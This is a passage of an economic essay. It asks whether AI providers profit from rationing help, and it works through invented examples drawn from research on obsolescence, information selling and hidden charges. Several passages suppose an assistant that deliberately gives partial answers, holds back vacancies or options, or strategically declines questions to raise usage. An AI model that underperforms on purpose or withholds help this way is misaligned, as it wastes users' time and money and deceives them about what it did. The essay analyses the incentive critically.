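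But the average hides large differences. An extra session could earn a profit in a country with many advertisers and lose money in one with none. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company also kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics at launch. More exchanges on those topics would only have added to its costs.

In August, OpenAI removed the limit on free text messages and moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. A company that expected to keep losing money on each message would have had reason to leave the limit in place. The Next Web thought OpenAI wanted to stop free users from leaving for rivals. OpenAI could have wanted that and also expected advertising to cover the cost later.

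According to Axios, OpenAI told investors it expected advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030. Even if it had earned at the August rate since February, it would have collected less than $600 million by the end of August. It would then have needed a rate of nearly $6 billion a year for the remaining four months to reach the 2026 target. A company so far short of its forecast has a strong reason to earn more from each user, and longer conversations are one way to do that.

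Extra messages don't always bring in more advertising revenue, because in most campaigns on ChatGPT advertisers pay per click or per result, such as a sale. A user who sends three more messages about a haircut may see three more advertisements and earn OpenAI nothing. The incentive to hold back is stronger with the car buyer, who may click on several dealers' advertisements while still comparing models, but may choose sooner if given all eight cars at once. If OpenAI keeps its promise of independent answers, though, the buyer's value to advertisers won't affect how many cars appear in the first reply.

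Anthropic cited this incentive when it promised in February to keep advertisements out of Claude. *Claude is a space to think* argued that even advertisements that don't affect the answers would tempt a company to maximise how long people spend with an assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also said that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". That is too strong, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, and in the formula profit on each session has the same effect whether it comes from an advertiser or the user. OpenAI similarly overstated its case when it wrote that spending on its metered service grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". Customers pay for tokens, and they pay more to get the same eight cars in two instalments.

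## When does it pay to solve a user's problem slowly?

A flat fee rewards quick solutions unless the subscriber will cancel once the problem is solved. Many needs, such as writing emails, recur from month to month, but others, such as finding a job or passing an exam, end once they are met. A person who subscribes only to find a job has no reason to keep paying after starting work.

Take a job seeker on the $20 plan from the earlier illustration, where each session costs the provider 10 cents. The other numbers are invented too. With full help, the job seeker uses 40 sessions a month and has a 50 per cent chance each month of finding work and cancelling. With slow help, the assistant mentions a few vacancies at a time and corrects one fault in the CV per visit. Sessions rise to 60 a month, and the chance of finding work falls to 20 per cent. The profit formula gives:

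full help: ($20 − $4) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $32

slow help: ($20 − $6) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $70

The provider earns $2 less each month but keeps the subscriber for five months instead of two. Slow help would pay as long as it raised retention above about 56 per cent. It would also pay on a metered plan that earns 10 cents per session, raising profit from $8 to $30. The job seeker pays $60 more in fees and, much worse, spends three more months out of work.

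However, people who find a job quickly may recommend the service. If each brought in an average of 0.55 new subscribers, and those subscribers recruited others at the same rate, full help would earn about $71 and slow help would no longer earn more.

The example also fits a general assistant poorly, because a subscriber who has found a job may still want help with the work. Fewer than one in twenty of OpenAI's subscribers leave each month, so few can be paying for a single short-lived need. The motive to solve problems slowly should be stronger for single-purpose services, such as exam preparation or dating apps.

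### The debate over planned obsolescence

Economists have long discussed a similar question about planned obsolescence, the practice of making physical goods, such as light bulbs, wear out sooner than they need to so that customers have to buy again. An AI provider that only half-solves a problem could likewise give the user a reason to return.

Peter Swan argued in *Durability of Consumption Goods* (1970) that even a monopolist may have no reason to sell short-lived bulbs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer will pay $3 for a year of light, and that a one-year bulb costs $1 to make and a two-year bulb $1.50. The customer will pay $6 for two years of light either way, so the monopolist earns $4.50 from one two-year bulb but only $4 from two one-year bulbs. It can exploit its customers through the price without making the product worse. Competing firms would also make the two-year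 bulb, because it provides light more cheaply, but they would sell it for close to $1.50. In Swan's analysis, competition lowers the price but doesn't change durability.

Jeremy Bulow's *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986) explains why a monopolist might still shorten a product's life. Once it has sold to the keenest buyers at a high price, it is tempted to cut the price to reach everyone else. Buyers who expect this will pay less now. If the product wears out quickly, the keen buyers soon return, so the seller has less reason to cut its price. A company that rents out its products doesn't need to shorten their lives for this reason, because it still owns them and a fall in price would reduce its own income.

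Bulow found that when there are a few large sellers, each has the monopolist's motive and another that can favor either more or less durable products. For example, a firm that makes longer-lasting products leaves less demand for its rivals later. The firms would generally gain by colluding to make their products less durable, so having several firms doesn't guarantee durable goods.

Swan's reasoning applies to advice if the provider charges for the result. Suppose the job-search service charged $100 once, which is what the slowly served subscriber pays over five months. Full help takes 80 sessions on average and costs the provider $8, leaving $92. Slow help takes 300 sessions and costs $30, leaving $70. Anyone willing to pay $100 for a five-month search should be willing to pay at least as much for a two-month one. In this example, slow help pays only because the provider charges by the month.

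But Swan's buyers know how long the bulb will last. A job seeker can't tell in advance whether an assistant will take two months or five, and may feel safer paying $20 for one month than $100 for a promise. Employers also influence the outcome, so it's hard for a provider to guarantee it.

Bulow's reasoning applies less well here. It depends on past sales reducing later demand, whereas one person's new job doesn't reduce the next person's need for help. A subscription is also a form of rental, although users keep the answers after they cancel. His point about rivals is more useful, because a competitor can help a user whose problem is only half solved. If a dissatisfied job seeker chose at random among five equally good assistants, the one that held back would get only a fifth of the further visits it had created.

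### Experts who release knowledge gradually

An expert may have reason to hold back knowledge even when she isn't paid by the month. Suppose she trains a novice who has no money, and neither can make a binding promise about the future. The novice can leave at any time, so if she taught him everything at once, he could go without paying her. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, found that she earns most by first teaching him, for free, just enough to produce 1/e (about 37 per cent) of what a fully trained worker would. He then works for her in exchange for the rest of the knowledge.

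An invented example shows where this figure comes from. A fully trained worker produces $100,000 a year, and the interest rate is 8 per cent. The novice starts at about $36,800. Each year he hands over what he has earned, and the expert teaches him enough to raise his output by 8 per cent. At that interest rate, producing 8 per cent more in every future year is worth exactly what he pays, so he gains nothing by leaving. After 13 payments he knows everything. The expert's total, in today's money, is:

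number of payments × $100,000 ÷ 1.08^(number of payments)

With 13 payments, this comes to about $478,000. To add a fourteenth, she would have to start him at a lower level, which would make every payment smaller and reduce the total slightly. At 4 per cent interest, training would take about 25 years, because patient people value future lessons more and the expert can spread them out further.

All of this delay is strategic, because the novice in the model could learn everything in the first year. Rayo, who later studied the problem with Drew Fudenberg, told the business school magazine Kellogg Insight that a master might take ten years to teach what a novice could learn in one or two.

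Most AI users can pay for an answer immediately, which removes this reason for delay. In Garicano and Rayo's 2013 version, a novice with enough savings buys all the knowledge at once. But a provider that charges a flat fee still can't collect a large sum at once, even from a job seeker for whom a quick result is worth thousands of dollars. It can collect more only by keeping the subscriber longer.

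The 2013 version also lets experts compete, although each can train only one novice. If experts teach in at most two stages, then in the outcome that suits them best, competition speeds up training for novices who have some money, but a novice with none learns no faster than under a monopolist. In the outcome that suits novices best, experts teach everything immediately for free. AI providers can serve millions of people at once, so they should compete harder for each user than experts who can each train only one novice.

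Information is also hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it before hearing it and has no reason to pay afterwards. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, consider an agent who may or may not be competent to carry out a firm's project. She can prove her competence, but neither side can commit to a later payment or disclosure. Her best strategy can be to give away some of the proof, which makes the firm more confident in her, and sell the rest in small pieces. The firm pays for each piece because it wants the next one. She still receives only part of what the information is worth, but she could get the maximum if a third party mediated the sale.

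AI providers rarely face this problem, because they collect subscriptions in advance and charge metered users automatically. They may still want to prove their quality to new users, but they can do that by fully solving a few problems for free.

*Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) shows that gradual selling can also be profitable when buyer and seller disagree about what information is worth. In a version of its example, a manager is 90 per cent sure that the company's data is safe, while a seller of security tests puts the chance at 50 per cent. The right decision about updating the firewall is worth $100 to the manager, so the manager would pay at most $10 for a conclusive test.

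The seller first offers a free, inconclusive test. The manager thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will reduce his confidence to 50 per cent, in which case he would pay $50 for the conclusive test, so he expects to pay $10 on average. The seller thinks the chance of that result is about 56 per cent, so she expects to earn about $28. If they agreed about the risk from the start, selling in stages would earn her no more than selling everything at once.

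The ChatGPT teaser about a mistake that could ruin a wolf cut similarly gives a satisfied user a new reason to worry. But in the model, the seller's free test is honest and the manager interprets it correctly, whereas a teaser can create doubt without any evidence.

Someone can also keep another person working longer by withholding information about how much work remains. In Ely and Szydlowski's *Moving the Goalposts* (2020), a principal, such as an employer, knows how hard a task is and commits in advance to a rule for disclosing this. The agent doing the work can quit at any time.

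Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a task is worth $10 to the agent and each hour of work costs him $1. An easy task takes 6 hours and a hard one takes 14, so he would refuse a task he knew to be hard. If 60 per cent of tasks are hard, he would also refuse a task of unknown difficulty, because it takes 10.8 hours on average. The principal therefore warns him at the start about a third of the hard tasks. If he hears no warning, the task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the expected time is 10 hours, which is just short enough for him to begin. If the task is hard, the principal tells him after four hours. Finishing is then just worth the 10 hours that remain, so he completes a task he would have refused if he had known at the start that it was hard.

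An exam-preparation service could do something similar by telling students they were nearly ready and revealing further gaps later. The service would be withholding a forecast rather than an explanation, and students who pass might welcome this. But it would have to know how much work remained, which a language model often can't judge.

An ad-funded service also gains from delay, but it loses its users if it never shows them anything useful. In the model in *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022), a platform holds users' attention longest by sending rare but highly informative messages. If it earns money only when users engage with material irrelevant to their decision, such as an advertisement they click on, it mixes that material with just enough useful information to keep them there. The paper compares this to a teacher who cares about learning but not about the test, while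 her student cares only about passing it. She supplies just enough test material to hold the student's attention while teaching other things. The platform's strategy works even if it can't commit to future messages, because users stay as uncertain as they were at the start until a decisive message arrives.

### What rival sources of information change

All but one of these results assume a single source of information. Knoepfle (2024), in *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, studies several sources that each want as many visits as possible from a user who has a decision to make. Before each visit, every source announces what it will reveal and with what probability. It must keep to that offer but can promise nothing about later visits. The user sees all the offers, then either visits one of the sources or stops and makes the decision.

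With only one source, the user gains nothing. Suppose a complete answer is worth $10 to a user and each visit takes $1 worth of time. The source can offer a one-in-ten chance of the complete answer at every visit. The user will then need ten visits on average, so the time spent cancels out the benefit.

Now suppose there are two sources. Either one's information is worth $8 alone, but the two together are worth $10, so once the user has heard one, the other adds only $2. Knoepfle proves that there is an equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, where each source gets visits worth just what it adds. Here each source gets two visits on average, so the user learns everything in four and keeps $6 of the benefit. This is the fastest equilibrium, but Knoepfle does not prove that competition will always lead to it. If both sources know everything, neither adds to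 the other, and the user needs only one visit. As the number of similar, independently informed sources grows, the total time the user needs falls towards zero.

These results hold only if the sources are substitutes, meaning that each is worth more to a user who has learned less from the others. Knoepfle gives an example where this fails, in which each of two sources can reveal how a different coin landed and the user wants to know whether the coins match. Either result is worthless without the other, so the second source can demand everything the answer is worth, whatever the user has already spent on the first. A user who foresees this won't visit either source.

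Leading AI models are trained on much of the same public text, so they should be close substitutes on common questions. By Knoepfle's reasoning, a provider could then gain few extra visits by rationing its help. In one version of Knoepfle's model, users can even be better off with overlapping sources than with more accurate independent ones, because overlap saves so much time. But an assistant that has helped a job seeker for months may have information that no rival has, so its provider could draw out the help for longer.

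In Knoepfle's model, users also know the chance that a visit will give them the full answer. But an assistant that holds back half the vacancies it has found doesn't tell the user. A user who takes each reply to be complete has no reason to choose a faster rival, even if several exist.

### When declining a question helps users later

Holding back answers can sometimes leave users better off. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) starts from the fact that AI models learn from forums such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. If everyone asks an AI about a new programming tool, forum users will write fewer answers about it, and later models will have less to learn from. The paper therefore considers an AI provider that declines some questions about new topics. In its model, users who get no answer ask on the forum, and the provider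 trains on the replies.

In one numerical example with ten rounds, the AI starts with no knowledge of a topic, while the forum's answers have a constant value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider declines every question in the first four rounds and answers every question after that. By round five, the AI is about 70 per cent accurate and serves 88 per cent of users. If it had answered from the start, it would be 59 per cent accurate and serve 71 per cent. Over all ten rounds, declining the early questions raises the provider's revenue by about 5 per cent and users' total benefit by about 8 per cent.

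Users gain partly because they lose little at the beginning, since the forum gives better answers than the AI for most of that time. In other cases the provider gains and users lose, which can happen if it turns people away when its own answers would have served them better. How a real provider held back would also matter. Taitler and Ben-Porat treat an open refusal and a deliberately poor answer as the same thing, but someone who trusts a poor answer may never ask on the forum.

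A provider that could answer profitably but declines in order to earn more later is rationing help, even if users benefit. The model has only one AI provider, and competition could end this rationing. Taitler and Ben-Porat point out that with several providers, users who are turned away may go to another AI instead of the forum. Every provider could gain from the new forum answers, but each may be unwilling to lose users to get them written.

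## Why might competition be expected to stop it?

Competition should end rationing if users can see how much help each service gives and can easily switch to a better one. A provider that held back would lose its users to a rival that gave full help at the same price. Economists have also explained why sellers might give full value even when buyers can't see quality in advance. Buyers may distrust a seller who doesn't disclose quality, and those who feel cheated may not come back.

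### When users can see what they get

In the earlier illustration, with invented prices, every provider charges a $15 subscription, answers in instalments and collects another $6 for extra usage. Suppose a rival offers complete help for $20. Users who count all the charges see that the rival is $1 cheaper and saves them time, so they all switch. The other providers could try to win them back with a subscription below $14, but they would then collect less than $20 per user, while needless exchanges have raised their cost to $21. To stay in business, they have to give complete help too.

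The rival wins because rationing wastes computation and the user's time without making the help any better. Users lose more from it than the provider gains, so a provider that drops the practice can set a price that leaves both itself and its users better off. Even a monopolist would drop it if it could charge for the result, for the reason Swan gave about light bulbs, so competition is only needed to bring down the price.

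The argument holds only if users can judge how complete the answers are before choosing a service, add up all the charges, and switch without expense or inconvenience. A rival must also have an equally good model and enough chips to serve everyone who wants to move. Users can see prices, usage caps and advertisements, and providers seem to compete on these, as when OpenAI lifted its limit on free messages. But a car buyer given five suggestions can't tell that the assistant could have named eight.

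### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, argued that sellers may reveal their quality even if no law requires it. For example, suppose five assistants give 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent (invented figures) of the useful content they could, and each provider knows its own figure and can prove it for free. If no provider publishes its figure, buyers expect the average, 80 per cent, so the two best gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 70 per cent from the rest, which gives the provider at 80 a reason to publish. The provider at 70 follows, because buyers would otherwise expect only 65 from it. Buyers can then infer that the one provider that hasn't published has the worst assistant.

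Competition leads sellers to disclose what they know voluntarily only if they can stay silent but cannot lie, and can easily prove what they say. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, notice when it is missing, and then assume the worst. They must also agree on what counts as better.

The reasoning works best for facts that a provider obviously knows. When OpenAI stopped stating how many times larger Pro's allowance was than Plus's, a sceptical reader could conclude that the multiple had fallen. But completeness has no standard measure, and a provider may never have tested its own assistant for it, so silence may mean only that nobody knows. Some users also prefer a short list and wouldn't see a high completeness score as good news, while naive users don't notice that anything is missing.

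Grossman applied the same reasoning to warranties, since buyers can take a seller's refusal to offer one as a sign of poor quality. An AI provider could promise a refund to anyone whose first answer was incomplete, but someone would have to decide whether an answer listing five cars, for example, was complete.

### The value of repeat custom

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, also writing in 1981, asked why a seller would keep a promise of quality that buyers can check only after paying and no court will enforce. In their account, the seller fears losing future sales. That fear deters cheating only if future sales are profitable, so the price has to stay above cost.

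In an example with invented numbers, a metered user who gets complete answers stays for 20 months and brings in a profit of $4 a month, or $80 in total. Drip-feeding raises the profit to $6 a month until the user notices and leaves, so it pays only if that takes at least 14 months. If a price war cuts the profit on complete answers to $1 a month, or $20 in total, and drip-feeding still adds $2 a month, the threshold falls to seven months. Drip-feeding pays sooner because the provider loses less when the user leaves.

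Klein and Leffler therefore expected buyers to distrust a price too low to give the seller a reason to keep its promises. They expected firms to compete on things other than price, such as by spending heavily on a brand that would become worthless if they lost their reputation.

This argument works only if users eventually notice the shortfall, blame the provider and leave, though they don't need to judge an answer in advance. The provider must also care about profits months or years away. It has more to lose from disappointing a profitable subscriber than a free user. OpenAI probably still loses money on the average free user, so it costs the company little when one leaves, unless that person would have upgraded or become valuable to advertisers.

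### How rivals affect the choice to show advertisements

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, modelled a similar choice between money now and users later. Each time a non-subscriber asks a question, an AI service answers with or without an advertisement. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Good experiences with ad-free answers make the user more likely to stay and eventually to subscribe, while repeated advertisements drive the user away. The service does best by following a cutoff rule, under which it shows an advertisement only if:

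advertising revenue × chance that the user reads the answer ≥ future profit gained by leaving the advertisement out

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an advertisement earns 8 cents if the user reads the answer, and half of users do, so its expected revenue is 4 cents. Suppose also that one ad-free answer in 10,000 persuades someone to subscribe, and a subscriber is worth $300. Leaving the advertisement out is then worth 3 cents, so the service shows it. The service would leave it out for a question on which advertisers paid only 4 cents, because the expected revenue would be 2 cents, or for a user who found advertisements more annoying.

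The model represents rivals only as a more attractive alternative for the user. If better rivals reduce the chance of reading from 50 to 30 per cent, the advertisement brings in 2.4 cents. That is less than 3 cents, so the service now leaves it out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that competition pushes services towards ad-free answers.

However, the conclusion depends on the assumption that the future gain from an ad-free answer grows, or at least does not shrink, as rivals improve. If the gain fell in the same proportion as reading, it would be 1.8 cents and the service would still show the advertisement. That could easily happen, because a user with good alternatives is also less likely to stay long enough to subscribe.

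The simulations offer little support for the assumption. They followed a few hundred simulated users for 20 periods and compared several policies under eight sets of market conditions. Always showing advertisements earned more early on but the least in the end under all eight. The best policy gave ad-free answers to between 64 and 93 per cent of non-subscribers, depending on the conditions.

But stronger competition did not raise that share, which was 84 per cent with strong rivals and 86 per cent with weak ones. This doesn't contradict the theoretical result, which compares the same user at the same point, while the averages cover different mixes of users. Strong rivals also reduced earnings from never showing advertisements more than earnings from always showing them. In the model's units, the first fell from 4.97 with weak rivals to 4.16 with strong ones, and the second from 1.35 to 1.34.

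The simulations also treat every subscriber as permanent, although many cancel in practice, and this makes ad-free answers look more valuable than they are.

The model is about advertisements, and even an ad-free answer in it could be incomplete. Replacing the advertising revenue with the profit from extra visits would leave the trade-off much the same. But users can see an advertisement and respond to it. Someone who doesn't realise that three cars are missing from an answer has no reason to read less, cancel or try a rival, so the future cost that restrains the service would be much smaller.

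A provider without rivals has a further reason to make some of its plans worse. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, modelled a monopolist that sells plans with different amounts of advertising. Advertisements make its middle plans less useful. This leaves subscribers to the ad-free plan with a poorer alternative, so the monopolist can charge them more for the same service. A rival with a good mid-priced plan would spoil this strategy. In the model, advertising can also pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none.

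### When advisers have different biases

Competition might help even if every provider's goals differ from those of its users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models. Each model is designed to help patients recover but also to favour the drugs of the company that pays for it. Every drug has one maker, so if all the makers fund a model, the models' biases cancel out in the average.

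In general, the result requires that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

user's benefit ≈ w₁ × provider 1's payoff + w₂ × provider 2's payoff + … + a constant

The weights can't be negative, and the approximation must hold for every action the user might take in every situation. If its error never exceeds ε, the user ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned adviser, one whose goals match the user's exactly.

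The proof starts from an equilibrium, in which no provider gains by changing its behaviour alone. Any provider could switch to answering as a perfectly aligned adviser would, but none would be better off, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average tracks the user's benefit to within ε, so the switch can't raise the user's benefit by more than 2ε, one ε for the error before the switch and one for the error after. This assumes that the switch would have the same effect whichever provider made it, which is true, for instance, if the user tests all the assistants and then uses only the best one.

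An invented example shows which biases cancel out. Two carmakers, A and B, each run an assistant. Each assistant's objective is the buyer's benefit, plus $600 if the buyer chooses its own company's car.

| | Buy car A | Buy car B | Keep the old car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's benefit | $1,000 | $1,400 | $1,500 |
| Assistant A's payoff | $1,600 | $1,400 | $1,500 |
| Assistant B's payoff | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
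| Average of the two | $1,300 | $1,700 | $1,500 |

If the buyer is choosing only between the two cars, the biases cancel. The average is $300 above the buyer's benefit for both, so it puts car B ahead by the right amount. But this buyer would do best to keep the old car, and the average is still highest for buying car B, because both assistants are biased towards a sale and averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

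A wish for more usage is a shared bias of this kind. In another invented example, a complete answer is worth $10 to a user who gets it in one visit and $7 to one who needs four, and every provider values the user's benefit plus $2 per visit. Each provider then values one visit at $12 and four visits at $15. Any weighted mix of their payoffs is higher for four visits, or equal for both if all the weights are zero. The theorem therefore can't guarantee the user more than the $7 that drip-feeding already gives, however many providers with the same interest are added.

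The example goes beyond the model of Collina and colleagues, in which a provider's payoff depends on what the user finally does and on the state of the world, not on how much the user talks to it. Their providers also get this payoff whichever assistant the user picks, just as a drug company profits from a prescription whoever recommended it. An AI company earns only from visits to its own service, so it wants to take visits from its rivals and wants each user to need many visits. Competition for visits could still stop drip-feeding, since a provider that gave full help in one visit would attract every user who could see the difference. This would be ordinary competition for informed customers rather than the cancelling of biases.

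Biases can also cancel out if every developer tries to serve users well and makes independent mistakes, because the average of many models will then be close to what users want. By the paper's formula, 415 models would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of keeping ε to 0.1 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a user with ten options and ten possible situations. Fewer may be needed, but the market has only a few leading developers, and they train on much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

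Collina and colleagues tested the idea by writing 100 variations of a prompt, each giving a language model slightly different preferences. The best weighted mix had about 52 per cent less error than the best single variation on ethical judgements, and over 70 per cent less on film ratings. In small simulated markets, going from one provider to two usually made users much better off. However, none of the variations stood to gain from being used more, and the theory assumes that users make the best possible use of every assistant.

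More choice does not always help, even when users can judge quality perfectly. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose which AI model to offer. In one example, two platforms offer different models that suit different groups of users, and average quality is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it, and average quality falls to 0.84 because the new model serves one group less well. The loss is small and comes from the platforms becoming too similar rather than from rationing.

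### Rivalry among AI providers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the strongest models available to the public, at similar prices. Similar prices could mean that the companies compete closely, or that none of them wants to start a price war.

They differ more over advertising. OpenAI shows advertisements on its cheapest plans, while Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude ad-free, without even "sponsored" links next to a conversation. Anthropic also bought Super Bowl advertising time that month to attack OpenAI over the issue, according to a Reuters report cited by Zhang and colleagues. Klein and Leffler would see this as spending on a reputation, since Anthropic would waste much of the money if it later broke the promise.

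The policy still held in late November 2026, according to Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad*. The article said that Anthropic's stock-market listing and large financial commitments could test it, and that advertisers were increasingly interested in reaching Claude's users. OpenAI has left itself more room, because its pledges allow it to add new ad formats and new ways of selling ads, as Battelle (2026) pointed out in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*.

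Users who object to advertisements can therefore switch to another provider, and some have. After OpenAI extended advertisements to Germany, Austria and 29 other European markets in August, Januschewsky (2026) announced a move away from ChatGPT in *ChatGPT zeigt jetzt Werbung. Der Punkt, an dem ich aussteige*, arguing that advertising had changed what kind of product it was, even though the advertisements were labelled and separate from the answers. One blogger's decision is weak evidence about users in general, but it shows competition working on a feature that anyone can see. Competition puts less pressure on Anthropic to give complete answers, because the company still earns more when metered users need extra exchanges.

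Competition also comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the leading providers all rationed help, users willing to accept a somewhat weaker model could switch to one of these, and many companies could compete to run it for them.

A company that runs such a model and charges by the token would have the same motive to prolong conversations as OpenAI or Anthropic. Users can avoid companies with that motive entirely only by running the model on their own computers, and few own machines powerful enough for the best models. Even then, the model would keep any tendencies its developer had trained into it.

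## Why might no rival expose the practice?

When one provider rations help, a rival could advertise this and sell complete help instead. In 1995 the economist Carl Shapiro argued that manufacturers have good reason to expose competitors that overcharge for supplies or repairs. A manufacturer that charged honest prices and explained them would win customers, and could keep part of what the overcharging had wasted. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* that such a manufacturer may win no customers, even if advertising is free.

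"Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets" tries to explain why sellers hide prices that they could easily publish. On Hewlett-Packard's website, for instance, finding the cost of printing took more clicks from a printer's home page than finding anything else about the printer. In one survey, only 3 per cent of printer owners said they knew this cost when they bought the machine.

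The paper's main example is a hotel. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and guests who haven't thought about extras end up paying $20 for parking, phone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition therefore brings the price of a room down to $80. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras and warns travellers about Hilton. But a traveller who heeds the warning can still book at Hilton, bring a mobile phone and take taxis. If the inconvenience is equivalent to paying $10, the stay costs $90 in total, less than Transparent's $100. The warning therefore saves travellers money at Hilton's expense but brings Transparent no guests.

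### When a hidden charge survives competition

In the full model, each provider sells a main product and an add-on. It sets both prices and decides whether to publish the add-on's price. That price can't exceed a cap, P, because a customer charged more would cancel, complain or find a last-minute way around it. A share A of buyers are naive. They ignore the add-on when they choose a provider, and buy it when they turn out to need it. Savvy buyers assume that a hidden price equals P, so they arrange in advance to do without the add-on. This takes effort worth E, which is less than P.

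Suppose that competition is perfect and the add-on costs nothing to supply. A provider that hides the price charges P, but only naive buyers pay it, so the add-on brings in A × P per customer on average. Providers compete for this income by cutting the price of the main product until they earn nothing overall:

price of the main product = cost − A × P

savvy buyer's total = cost − A × P + E

A rival that publishes honest prices has to charge at least the cost. Savvy buyers, and naive ones who have learned from its advertising, will choose it only if this is less than their total at the shrouding provider. That requires E to be greater than A × P. Shrouding therefore survives if:

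A × P > E

The published paper gives the same condition as α > e/p̄, where α is A, e is E and p̄ is P. (In Gabaix and Laibson (2005), the working-paper version, α stands for the savvy share instead.)

If A × P is less than E, providers can do better by publishing their prices. They charge E for the add-on, the most that savvy buyers will pay rather than avoid it, and take E off the main product. Everyone then buys the add-on, pays a total equal to the provider's cost, and spends no effort on avoidance. In *Shrouded Attributes*, Sarver (2024) shows how shrouding breaks down in the hotel example when only a quarter of guests are naive. Hilton can then cut the room price only to $95, so a savvy guest's total is $105, including the inconvenience of avoiding the extras. A rival that openly charges $95 for the room and $9 for the extras attracts these guests and makes $4 on each.

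### An honest AI plan that nobody buys

This AI example uses invented numbers. Giving a subscriber everything they need costs the provider $20 a month. An honest plan charges that amount and finishes the job. A rival plan spreads its help over many partial answers, so that subscribers use up their allowance early and need $20 of extra usage to finish a task. The extra usage costs the provider nothing more to supply. Sixty per cent of users are naive and pay the extra charge. The rest avoid it by writing careful instructions and checking that they worked, which takes $5 worth of effort.

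Extra usage brings in 60 per cent of $20, or $12 per subscriber, so competition cuts the plan's price by $12, to $8.

| | Plan | Extra usage | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan, any user | $20 | – | – | $20 |
| Shrouding plan, naive user | $8 | $20 | – | $28 |
| Shrouding plan, savvy user | $8 | – | $5 | $13 |

Naive users are $8 worse off than under the honest plan, and savvy users are $7 better off. The average user loses $2, because the savvy 40 per cent each waste $5 of effort. The provider breaks even, because its $8 profit on each naive user pays for its $12 loss on each savvy one. It would like to get rid of the savvy users, but it can't raise the plan's price without losing naive users too.

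The honest provider attracts neither group, because naive users compare its $20 price with $8 and savvy users compare it with $13. To win savvy users, it would have to charge less than $13 and lose more than $7 on each.

Explaining the trick to naive users doesn't help a rival either. Once they understand it, they can stay on the shrouding plan and write careful instructions, which reduces their total from $28 to $13. The honest plan still looks expensive to these newly savvy users. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Teaching customers makes them less profitable, so no provider wants to do it, although the customers would benefit.

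Teaching only some of the naive users can do harm. If their share fell from 60 to 40 per cent, shrouding would survive, since 40 per cent of $20 is $8, which is more than $5. Shrouding breaks down only if the naive share falls below 25 per cent. But the discount would shrink to $8, so the remaining naive users would pay $12 above cost instead of $8. The average user would waste $3 instead of $2, because more people would be writing defensive instructions.

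A market can also get stuck with hidden charges that it could have avoided. Suppose that when any provider explains the hidden charge, two thirds of naive users take note. Only 20 per cent of users then remain naive, too few to make shrouding worthwhile. No provider would gain by going back to a $20 extra if they all explained their charges, but while they all hide them, none gains by being the first to explain. This suggests that the customs of a young market, such as the one for AI services, could have lasting effects.

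In the model, providers set their prices only once, but a real shrouding provider that lost $12 on every newly taught user would soon have to raise its fee. Dahremöller (2013), in *Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage*, added long-term strategic considerations to the model and found that they can give a firm a reason to reveal what others hide.

### When the price cannot fall any further

Shrouding providers earn nothing extra in the model so far, because they give all the income from naive users back as a discount. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) examines what happens if the advertised price can't fall far enough for that, as when a service is already free. A provider could pay people to sign up, but Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka point out in *Exploitative Innovation* (2016) that this would attract people who took the money and avoided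 the later charges. Firms therefore behave as if there were a price floor at or slightly below zero.

In this version, buyers can't avoid the hidden charge. Again using invented numbers, suppose a free assistant is worth $7 a month to its users and costs $4 to supply, and later leads them into $16 of charges they didn't foresee. The provider makes $12 on each user, and rivals can't compete that profit away by cutting the price, because it is already zero.

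They could still compete by exposing the charges. Nobody who knew about them would pay $16 for something worth $7, so a provider that exposed them and charged $7 in total would win the whole market and make $3 per user. Providers prefer to keep quiet if:

market share × (lowest possible price + hidden charge − cost) ≥ value to the user − cost

With three equal providers, each gets a third of $12, or $4 for every user in the market. That is more than the $3 it would earn by exposing the charges, so all three keep quiet. With six providers, each gets only $2, so one of them will expose the charges. Savvy users also make exposure more likely. If 40 per cent of users knew about the charges and stayed away, each of the three providers would earn only $2.40 by keeping quiet, and would earn more by exposing the charges.

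More competition protects users only if the assistant is worth more than it costs to provide. If it were worth only $3, no provider could sell it at a profit to people who understood the charges, so all of them would keep quiet, however many there were.

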